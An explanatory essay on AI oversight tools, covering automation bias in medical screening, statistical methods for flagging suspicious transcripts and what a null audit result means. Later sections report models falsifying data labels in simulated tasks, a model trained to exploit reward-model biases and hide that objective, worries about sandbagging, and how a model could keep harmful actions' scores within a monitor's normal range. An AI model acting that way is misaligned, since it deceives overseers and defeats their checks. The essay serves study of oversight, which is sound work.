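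*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at brain scans for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable. When the AI had placed a false mark on the same scans, they rated only 7 of 30 as unremarkable. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had only a few readers, so one unusual person could change these figures a lot.

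*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI system on ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. As AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports, the set included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked. With AI, the median share of those cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%, but the share of those healthy cases that they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

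If readers had simply followed the marks, the second result would have been the opposite. The system printed a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, the AI placed three marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. But both results also fit a general shift towards recalling fewer women in the round with AI, which always came second. Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that readers looked less carefully at the missed cancers when they had the AI, although the differences were small. Their eyes settled on points 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times a second without it.

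Other recent experiments report lower rates of automation bias, partly because they measure it differently. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan in which readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, and the rate of automation bias was 7%. That rate counts only cases in which an expert gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice, not those in which the expert would have been wrong anyway.

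### Screening trials that score each examination

Recent screening programmes use AI both to mark suspicious areas on mammograms and to decide how many people should read each one. The best-known example is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains, the AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination.

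According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, without a significant rise in false alarms. The AI group also had 12% fewer cancers appear between screenings, but that difference was not statistically significant. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, from 2 readings per examination to an average of 1.12, so about 12% of examinations went to a second reader.

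These results are much better than those for the older software, but the display cannot account for all of the difference. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the AI in MASAI both sorted the examinations and supported the radiologists' decisions. The AI was also far more accurate than software from the early 2000s. Sorting could affect readers even without any marks on the images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that if a reading list contains an unusually high share of cancers, radiologists may unconsciously change how much evidence they require before recalling a woman.

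Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, found a benefit with no display. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, while the AI acted as a third reader. If its score passed a fixed cut-off, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than the usual two readers. The AI's results could not distract the radiologists during their first reading, and a low score did not remove a case that a radiologist had flagged.

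### Explanations without content

An explanation can also gain people's trust without telling them anything. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed if the person gave no reason, 94% if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% if the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When it was twenty pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed with the real one. People seem to have paid more attention to the reason when agreeing meant a longer wait.

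Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people either real explanations, empty ones or none for meal recommendations made by software. People who received empty explanations reported about as much trust in the software as those who received real ones. The study was small and measured reported trust in low-stakes recommendations, so it does not show that an overseer would approve a dangerous action because of an empty explanation.

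Attribution maps can create suspicion of a sound model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some image classifiers to rely on a planted artefact and others not to. The maps could make a model appear to rely on an artefact when it did not. They were also poor at revealing real reliance on an artefact if the user did not already know what to look for, so an overseer could clear a faulty model. They did especially badly when such an artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

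People do not always act on such maps. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues (2020), participants who had to spot defective models relied mainly on the models' predictions and failed to identify the defects from the maps. A misleading map can therefore have little influence if the reader has other information to use.

AI overseers can also follow false leads. In AuditBench, the AI investigator pursued a tool's false confessions, much as a radiologist looks first at a marked area.

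### When highlights improve decisions

Even a correct highlight draws attention away from other places, which can be useful. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate overall and took no longer. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time on areas with lesions and, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, less time on the rest of the breast. The same shift of attention would be harmful if the AI had marked the wrong area.

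Searching for themselves before they see the marks also helps people. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to find cancers that researchers had pasted into one in ten mammograms. In one experiment, the students saw the marks either immediately or only if they asked for them after giving a first answer. When the marks were optional, students requested them on 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared immediately (32% compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

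In a second experiment, Kunar always showed the marks after the students' first answer. The students missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared immediately, with no increase in false alarms. But searching first does not fully protect against over-reliance. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who knew that marks would follow examined less of an image on their first look.

Trust also depends on how hard a highlight is to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of the AI's answers when they made those answers much easier to check than to work out from scratch. An overseer can easily check a highlight on the command that deleted a file by comparing the command with the user's instructions. A highlight on a feature labelled "deception" is much harder to check,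 because the transcript may not show what the feature represents.

### Ignoring some highlights and trusting others

The same person can ignore one highlight and trust another without examining either. Suppose an overseer can dismiss a highlight, accept it or check it, and that wrongly dismissing or accepting one is as bad as losing 10 minutes. If the highlights are right a fraction q of the time, the average loss is 10q minutes from dismissing one and 10(1 − q) minutes from accepting one. The overseer picks the option with the smallest average loss.

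| Share of highlights that are right | If a check costs 3 minutes | If a check costs 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| 40% | Check | Dismiss |
| 60% | Check | Accept |
| 90% | Accept | Accept |

A heavier workload makes each minute spent checking more valuable for other work. In the table, when that value doubles, a careful overseer stops checking and instead dismisses the 40% tool's highlights and accepts the 60% tool's. An observer would see alert fatigue in the first case and automation bias in the second, although the overseer has stopped checking in both. Real overseers do not calculate like this, and a missed sabotage attempt could do far more harm than the loss of 10 minutes, which would make checking worthwhile even when highlights are rarely right.

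The model uses the true accuracy of each tool, but people have to go by what they have experienced or heard. A radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* suggested that many colleagues might distrust new AI because they had bad experiences with the older software. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which may have had the opposite effect. People could come to trust a meaningless highlight in the same way if the tool's other features worked well.

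Time pressure can also make over-trust more harmful without making it more common. In Aubreville's experiment, pathologists under time pressure did not abandon correct judgments more often, but their estimates moved further towards the AI's. Pathologists who were more experienced or more confident in their own ability relied on the AI less. Greater confidence in a decision made with AI was associated with greater reliance on it, so an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that they checked the AI's output independently.

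### People who oversee AI agents

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets human overseers remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The Act originally applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most of those systems.

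Knowing that the marks can be wrong probably helps, but it may not be enough. Moher and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people to ignore the marks completely reduced both the misses and the false alarms that wrong marks caused, but people still relied on the marks to some extent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than its user can follow, while the user is also trying to finish a task. As the agent takes over more of the work, the user gets less practice at it and becomes less able to notice when something is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the better the machine gets, the less prepared people are for the rare occasions when they have to step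 in.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could affect an agent's training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident, easily skimmed plans that tired users approve. They describe this loop as potential and do not demonstrate it. Much of their evidence for declining skills comes from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Most of the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study approved a dangerous command even early in a session, so gradual decline is not the whole problem.

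More direct evidence on the shortcuts people take comes from research, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers often trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts are reasonable ways to save time, but they leave the agent's actual actions unexamined.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but argue that people need judgment to use an explanation and that an explanation can itself increase unwarranted trust. The maze experiments suggest that this effect depends on how easily people can check the explanation. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the comparison with search engines, which people gradually learned to use critically. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge,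 whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a longer plan.

Their proposals include having users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which resembles Kunar's second experiment, and rotating people between tasks. They also warn against measuring success by approval, and this warning applies to oversight tools too. If a developer chooses between two tools by how often overseers accept their highlights, a persuasive tool that always highlights something could beat an accurate one that often highlights nothing.

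## How can a tool decide that nothing is worth showing?

A tool can arrive at an empty result in five steps:

1. Keep the raw score of every item.
2. Collect the scores that the same tool gives to known null cases.
3. Work out how often a null case scores as high as the new item.
4. Correct for the number of items searched.
5. Show the items that pass, or an empty list if none does.

Steps 3 and 4 come from statistics, and under certain assumptions they limit how often the tool raises a false alarm.

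### Comparing a score with null cases

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a comparison that works with any scoring tool, even one whose workings nobody understands. If high scores are suspicious, the conformal p-value of a new item has the same form as the earlier comparison with random networks:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (number of null scores + 1)

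Suppose a developer has scores for 99 harmless transcripts, and two of them are at least as high as a new transcript's score. The p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03, where each added 1 counts the new transcript. If the new transcript is also harmless and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 3% chance of being in the top three.

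The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, but new null cases must resemble the old ones. The developer also has to keep the null cases out of the scorer's training data, because a scorer may give familiar cases unusually low scores.

When problems are rare, most transcripts with a p-value as small as 0.03 are still harmless, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 97% chance that something is wrong.

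The false-alarm rate is also correct only on average across all the null sets a developer might have collected. Bates and colleagues show that with 100 null scores and a cut-off of 0.1, there is about a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 15%. With 1,600 null scores, even a rate above 12% is very unlikely. They also offer a stricter version that raises the p-values enough to be valid for at least 90% of null sets, but it misses more problems. With 1,000 null scores, it turns a p-value of 0.025 into about 0.038.

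### Correcting for the number of places searched

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule is a common correction. The tool sorts the p-values of all m items from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit:

limit for the i-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × i / m

It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that item and all items with smaller p-values. Here is the rule applied to two transcripts with ten passages each:

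| Rank of the p-value | Limit | One transcript | Another transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.012 | Above 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.04 | Above 0.2 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.020 to 0.050 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.2 |
| Passages flagged | | 1 | 0 |

A plain cut-off of 0.05 would have flagged three passages in one transcript and one in the other. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, one low p-value can also help get another passage flagged. If the two smallest p-values were 0.007 and 0.009, the tool would flag both passages even though 0.007 is above the limit for rank 1, because chance is less likely to produce two such low values than one.

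The rule controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are false, counting a case without flags as zero. In a null case, every flag is false, so even one flag makes the share 100%. A false discovery rate of 5% therefore means that at most 5% of null cases get any flags. With a plain cut-off of 0.05 and ten independent passages, about 40% of null cases would get at least one.

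All the conformal p-values in a batch depend on the same null scores, so an unusual null set affects all of them together. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule still limits the average share of false flags. But Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values to judge whether anything in a batch is wrong, can raise too many false alarms. If the batch is three times as large as the null set, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them about 20% of the time. A modified version fixes this. The share of false flags in any one batch can still be well above the average, and *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops limits on that share.

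The proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg rule also assumes that null items are independent, but passages from the same transcript are not. For example, a harmless transcript about weapons research may score high throughout. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing only the highest passage score in each transcript with the highest scores in null transcripts of similar length. This comparison also accounts for the number of passages, so the tool only has to correct for the number of transcripts.

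### How many null scores a tool needs

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule at 5% flags a single passage among 1,000 only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The smallest possible p-value with n null scores is 1/(n + 1), so the tool needs about 20,000 null scores. With 9,999, a passage that scored above all of them would get a p-value of 0.0001, and the tool could flag it only if at least one other passage also scored above them all.

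Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule of thumb for the amount of data needed:

null scores needed ≈ number of tests / (level × number of detectable problems)

At a level of 5%, 1,000 passages with 10 detectable problems require about 2,000 null scores, while 1,000 passages with 100 detectable problems require about 200. A tool therefore needs the most null scores when problems are rare, as they usually are in oversight. Mary and Roquain also prove that when there are far fewer null scores than tests, no method that relies only on the scores can, in general, control false discoveries and still find nearly as much as it would with the exact null distribution.

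Sometimes the data can supply their own null cases. Mary and Roquain describe a search for faint galaxies with about 3.3 million tests. Astronomers looked for bright peaks and used the dark dips, turned upside down, as null cases, because noise should produce both peaks and dips while a galaxy should produce only a peak. Oversight tools rarely have data with this kind of symmetry, although networks with random weights can serve as null cases for claims about what a model learned in training.

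Twenty null transcripts with 1,000 passages each would also supply 20,000 scores, but far fewer independent ones. Searching fewer places reduces the number of null scores needed. If a developer tests only the 20 actions in a transcript that deleted or sent something, 400 null scores are enough, but the tool will miss any problem elsewhere.

### Testing a region that the network selected

An attribution map creates a further problem, because the network picks the region that the overseer then tests. In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) demonstrate this by using an attribution method to highlight a region of each brain scan, then comparing the region's average brightness with that of the same region in a healthy person's scan. For one scan without a tumour, an ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.00 after rounding, which looks like overwhelming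 evidence of a difference.

The ordinary test assumes that someone chose the region before looking at the scan. But the tool highlighted the region because it stood out, partly due to noise. The test then counted the same noise as evidence, which statisticians call double-dipping.

A tool can correct for this selection by comparing a highlighted passage only with null passages that would also be highlighted. As a simpler example, suppose null scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a tool highlights only passages that score above 2. One highlighted passage scores 2.1. About 79% of highlighted null passages score at least that high, so this one doesn't stand out, even though only 1.8% of all null passages score as high. A passage that scored 3.5 would stand out, since only about 1% of highlighted null passages score that high.

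Miwa and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole network. They calculate how often noise would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, counting only the cases in which the method would have highlighted exactly the same region. An exact calculation is possible because many image networks are made of linear pieces. Their program changes the brightness of the region step by step and records where the highlighted region stays the same.

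With this correction, the p-value for the scan without a tumour rose to 0.43, while the p-value for a scan with a tumour still rounded to 0.00. On simulated images of pure noise, the corrected test kept false alarms at the intended 5%, but the ordinary test did not. The researchers also tried dividing the cut-off by the number of regions the method could have highlighted. This controlled false alarms too but found the fewest real regions, because an image with n pixels has 2^n possible regions.

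In *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) extend the method to brain-wave recordings. They compare the highlighted parts with the unhighlighted parts, so they don't need a healthy person's recording as a reference. They also point out that an analyst cannot choose a region with one half of the data and test it with the other, because the map explains a single input. *si4onnx* (2025) presents a Python package that calculates such p-values and lets users add their own ways of choosing regions.

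A low p-value from these tests means that the highlighted region differs from the reference, not that the network had a good reason to rely on it. The methods also assume bell-curve noise of known or estimated size, which suits scanner data better than the words in a transcript. But an overseer of an AI agent can often get more data, so they can look for a suspicious pattern in half of the agent's transcripts and test for it in the other half. This avoids double-dipping, but it tests a claim about the agent's general behaviour, not about one transcript.

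### When a flag is worth its cost

A p-value does not take into account how bad a miss would be. Let q be the probability that a passage is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the passage costs (1 − q)F on average, and leaving it unflagged costs qM. Flagging is cheaper when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which means

q > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the tool should flag even a passage with a 97% chance of being harmless. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule at 5% is far stricter because it is designed so that at least 19 in 20 flags are right on average. An overseer who fears misses could raise the level to 50%. A single flag among 1,000 passages would then need about 2,000 null scores instead of 20,000, but up to half of all null cases could get a flag.

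Some people argue that over-flagging is always the safe choice because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm. We can test this with the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, 10 of them harmful. The selective tool flagged 9 of the harmful transcripts and about 500 harmless ones. The table gives the total loss under three policies, with one false alarm as the unit, assuming readers recognise every harmful transcript that the tool flags.

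| Cost of one miss | Flag nothing | Use the selective tool | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 550 | 9,990 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 9,990 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,500 | 9,990 |

When the penalty for a miss is 50, flagging nothing gives the lowest total penalty, because only about 1.8% of the selective tool's flags are right, just below the 2% needed to justify flagging. Flagging everything becomes the best policy when the penalty for a miss is 10,000, so over-flagging can be right for catastrophic risks.

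But this depends on readers being as careful with 10,000 flags as with 509. If they recognise 90% of the harmful transcripts that the selective tool flags, they catch 8.1 of the 10 on average. If the tool flags everything, they have to recognise more than 81% to do better. If they recognise only half, they will miss more harmful transcripts and read thousands more harmless ones, so flagging everything would be worse however much harm a miss does. There is reason to doubt that readers would recognise more than 81%. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, and Turan's simulation of a reviewer with limited capacity also supports this doubt.

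The threshold can include this loss of attention. In an example from Bates and colleagues, someone has to review each flagged financial transaction by hand and perhaps contact the customer. Time spent on one flag is not available for the next, whether or not the flag is right. If each flag costs an extra A in worse or later reading of the others, the rule becomes

q > (F + A) / (F + M)

With F = 1, M = 50 and A = 1, the threshold rises from about 2% to about 4%. A depends on the workload, so the same tool should flag fewer items for a team that already has more flags than it can read.

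The rule works only if q is a well-calibrated probability. A developer can estimate q by grouping past cases by score and calculating the fraction of each group that was harmful, but this requires known harmful cases as well as null ones.

### Language models that can answer "no issue"

A language model that reviews AI behaviour needs instructions that allow it to return an empty list. Its options should include "no issue" and, separately, "cannot tell", so that an overseer doesn't mistake abstention for a clean result. Even when a model is allowed to abstain, it may not do so.

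Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present a test of this by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version asked 6,000 difficult factual questions without letting the models search for answers. It told the models to answer only if they were confident, and that abstaining was better than being wrong. The guess rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is

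wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The November 2026 figures in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) show that OpenAI's newest models still guess more often than not when they lack the answer. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Month of the figure | Guess rate |
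|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | October 2026 | 4% |

The two Gemini models show that a leading model can abstain most of the time when it lacks the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than its predecessor, so newer models are not always better at abstaining.

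The guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it was wrong on about 5% of all questions. Argon answered 48% correctly and was wrong on about 2%. If a wrong answer does more than roughly four times as much harm as a right one does good, Argon is the better choice, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. These figures measure factual recall, and a model that guesses at facts won't necessarily report nonexistent faults in a transcript at the same rate.

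Jackson and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test or training reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong one. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 0 without a penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The main AA-Omniscience score uses a penalty of 1. In its wider ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and avoiding wrong guesses at 5%.

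Rewarding abstention can also go too far. In 2025, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. An oversight tool could similarly learn to always answer "no issue", which is nearly always right when harmful transcripts are rare. Developers therefore have to include enough harmful examples and penalise misses more heavily than false alarms.

A tool can also use an agreement filter, which shows a fault only if several reviewers report it. Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree lowers false alarms to 1% and detection to 81%. But if one reviewer repeats half of the other's false alarms, the false alarm rate falls only to 5%. Several answers from one model may share even more mistakes, as they did in Mahmud's test on hardware code. For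 activation oracles, however, agreement among samples was a fairly good guide. If the reviewers disagree, the tool should report the disagreement instead of an empty result.

### Where these methods fail

The false-alarm guarantees fail if the data change. Suppose a developer collects null scores from short chats, where they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and sets a cut-off that 5% of null cases exceed. If the developer then uses the tool on long coding sessions, where harmless cases score 1 point higher, it will flag 26% of them. If they score 1 point lower, it will flag only 0.4%, but harmful cases may also fall below the cut-off. The check for backdoors described earlier had this problem when it flagged two of six clean models, some of which had different training settings. The developer could fix the cut-off with new null cases from the coding sessions, but someone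 has to establish that those cases are harmless.

Null sets can contain harmful cases that nobody noticed, and if a kind of misbehaviour is common in the null set, the tool will treat it as normal. Suppose 10 of 999 "null" transcripts are harmful and have the highest scores. A new harmful transcript that scores above all the truly harmless ones but below those 10 gets a p-value of 11/1,000, or 0.011, instead of about 0.001. If the tool is checking 20 transcripts and no other p-value is low, the limit for a flag is 0.0025, so the tool misses the new transcript.

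Overcautious cleaning causes the opposite error. If a developer discards the 5% of harmless transcripts with the highest scores because they look suspicious, about 5% of new harmless transcripts will score above everything that remains and get the lowest possible p-value.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. If a model is unusually careful in the tests that supply the null cases, its ordinary harmless work may score higher and cause false alarms. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and that users should worry about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement. If a model can learn what a monitor rewards, it may be able to keep the scores of its harmful actions within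 the range of the null cases. The tool would then compute high p-values and show an empty list, even if the null set were large and perfectly clean.

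## When is "nothing found" evidence that nothing is there?

A null result should lower an overseer's estimate of the chance that a model has a problem. How far it should fall depends on how often the tool would have found the problem if there had been one. Suppose 2% of models have a hidden fault, and a tool wrongly flags 5% of sound models. If p is the share of models with a fault, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of a fault after the tool finds nothing is

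p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If the tool detects 60% of faults, the probability that a fault is present after it finds nothing is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.931), or about 0.85%. If it detects 10%, the probability is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.931), or about 1.9%, which tells the overseer hardly more than the 2% estimate from before the audit.

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a null result |
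|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 60% | 0.85% |
| 90% | 0.21% |
| 99% | 0.02% |

A tool with a detection rate of 5% would flag faulty and sound models equally often, so finding nothing would not be evidence that a model is sound. The false-alarm rate matters less unless it is very high. With a detection rate of 60%, the chance that a model is faulty when the tool finds nothing is 0.81% if the tool never raises a false alarm, and 1.6% if it flags half of all sound models.

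Every figure in the table is low because few models have faults to begin with. An auditor who found nothing with the 10% tool could truthfully say that the model is probably fine, but only for that reason. If half of all models had a fault, a model in which the same tool found nothing would still have a 49% chance of having one.

A single detection rate can also hide differences between kinds of fault. Suppose 1.25% of models have an obvious fault and 0.75% have a subtle one, and the tool catches 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones. Its overall detection rate is then 60%. After a null result, the chance of an obvious fault falls from 1.25% to 0.13%, but the chance of a subtle one falls only from 0.75% to 0.72%. An overseer who mainly fears a model that hides its faults well should use the 10% detection rate rather than the overall 60%.

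### How other fields report absence

A chemist who finds no lead in a water sample usually reports that the lead is below the limit of detection, rather than zero. To find this limit, the chemist measures blanks (samples without lead) and sets a cut-off that only 5% of them exceed. If the readings of blanks follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the cut-off is 1.645σ above their average. The limit of detection is the concentration at which 95% of samples would exceed the cut-off. If the noise stays the same, this limit is another 1.645σ higher, or 3.29σ above the blank average. With a σ of 0.1 micrograms per litre, the chemist would report a sample below the cut-off as containing "less than 0.33 micrograms per litre".

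To find the smallest amount of lead a test can reliably detect, a chemist needs blanks, which contain no lead, and samples with known amounts of it. An AI auditor can use cases known to contain nothing of concern as blanks, but deception has no unit comparable to an amount of lead. A developer could partly address this by training models to sabotage 10%, 1% or 0.1% of their tasks and reporting the lowest rate that the audit catches 95% of the time. That limit would apply only to the kind of sabotage the developer had trained.

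Statisticians use equivalence tests to show that two things are nearly the same, for example a generic drug and the original. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference cannot show this, because a small enough study would miss almost any difference. In an equivalence test, researchers state the largest difference they would tolerate in either direction, then check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose an old and a new model each misbehave in 3 of 100 tests. The measured difference is zero, but the interval runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points. If a rise of one point would matter, 100 tests per model are too few. If each model misbehaved in 300 of 10,000 tests, the interval would be about ±0.4 points, which is narrow enough. AI audits often lack an agreed margin, and if a single act of sabotage could be catastrophic, the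 tolerable margin may be too small for any practical test to confirm.

The rule of three applies when no events are observed. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. If 1,000 trials produce no events, the upper bound on p is about 0.3%.

This bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tool detects every event. AI audits can violate all three assumptions. For example, ten conversations that start from the same scenario may provide little more evidence than one. If the tool detects only a share t of the events, the bound rises to 3/(n × t), so a tool that detects 10% of them would need 10,000 trials to support the same 0.3% bound.

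A small sample can easily miss rare misconduct. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were enough to detect the behaviour in that model.

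### Planted weapons in airport luggage

Auditors can estimate a detection rate with positive controls, as airports have done for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the American introduction of Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional images of guns and other weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The software inserts the images at random during ordinary work and records whether the officer reports them. Since officers do not know which X-rays have been altered, they cannot pay closer attention only when they are being tested.

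The planted images also make weapons appear more often, which should reduce officers' tendency to miss rare targets. The records can show how detection changes during a shift as well. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for airport security, cites a study in which the share of planted items that officers caught fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then fell increasingly fast. A bag that an officer clears late in a busy shift is therefore slightly more likely to contain a weapon than one the same officer clears at the start. Anthropic's test of permission prompts used fake dangerous commands as the same kind of positive control.

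Estimating a detection rate reliably takes a lot of data. If an officer catches 40 of 50 planted items, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, whereas 400 of 500 would narrow the range to about 76–83%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data for this reason. It also recommends a large library of images that represent the items officers should find. An officer who has seen the same twenty guns many times may recognise those images without being good at finding guns.

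In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some planted images look artificial, which could undermine the method. If officers learn to spot the digital edges around a planted gun, their recorded detection rate will be too high, and the airport will put too much trust in the bags they clear.

### A model with a planted objective

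In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks ran a positive control for audits of whole models. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They invented 52 biases for these reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and gave the model documents describing them. The model learned to exploit the biases, including some it had never been rewarded for exploiting. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective.

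Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. An outside auditor with the fourth team's access could have reported in good faith that nothing was wrong.

The result shows that such audits can work, but gives little information about how often they do. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, at which all three attempts would succeed about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). All the teams examined the same model, so anything that made this objective easy to find would have helped every team. The exercise included no clean model, so it didn't measure a false-alarm rate.

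Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. The teams with the training data could search for the documents about biases, but no such documents would describe an objective that arose by accident. Narrow training can also leave unusually clear traces in a model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, simple classifiers identified a model's secret word with almost perfect accuracy, even from its activations on unrelated requests. The classifiers may have recognised the individual models instead of the words, but a real fault might not provide that clue either. The AI reviewers in Mahmud's hardware test missed about three times as many real bugs as artificial ones.

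A planted fault can also be harder to find than a real one, because researchers often train the model to conceal it, while an accidental fault may not be concealed. A detection rate from planted faults is therefore a rough guide, and is more useful if the auditors plant several kinds of fault and report a rate for each.

### Oracles that could not name a word

A tool can pass a positive control for one concept and be nearly blind to another. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, from July 2026, tested whether an activation oracle gets better at auditing a particular model if its developers train it on that model's activations. The target models each had one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and had learned to give hints without saying it. The researchers compared three kinds of oracle:

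| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Exact word found | Word or a close associate found |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
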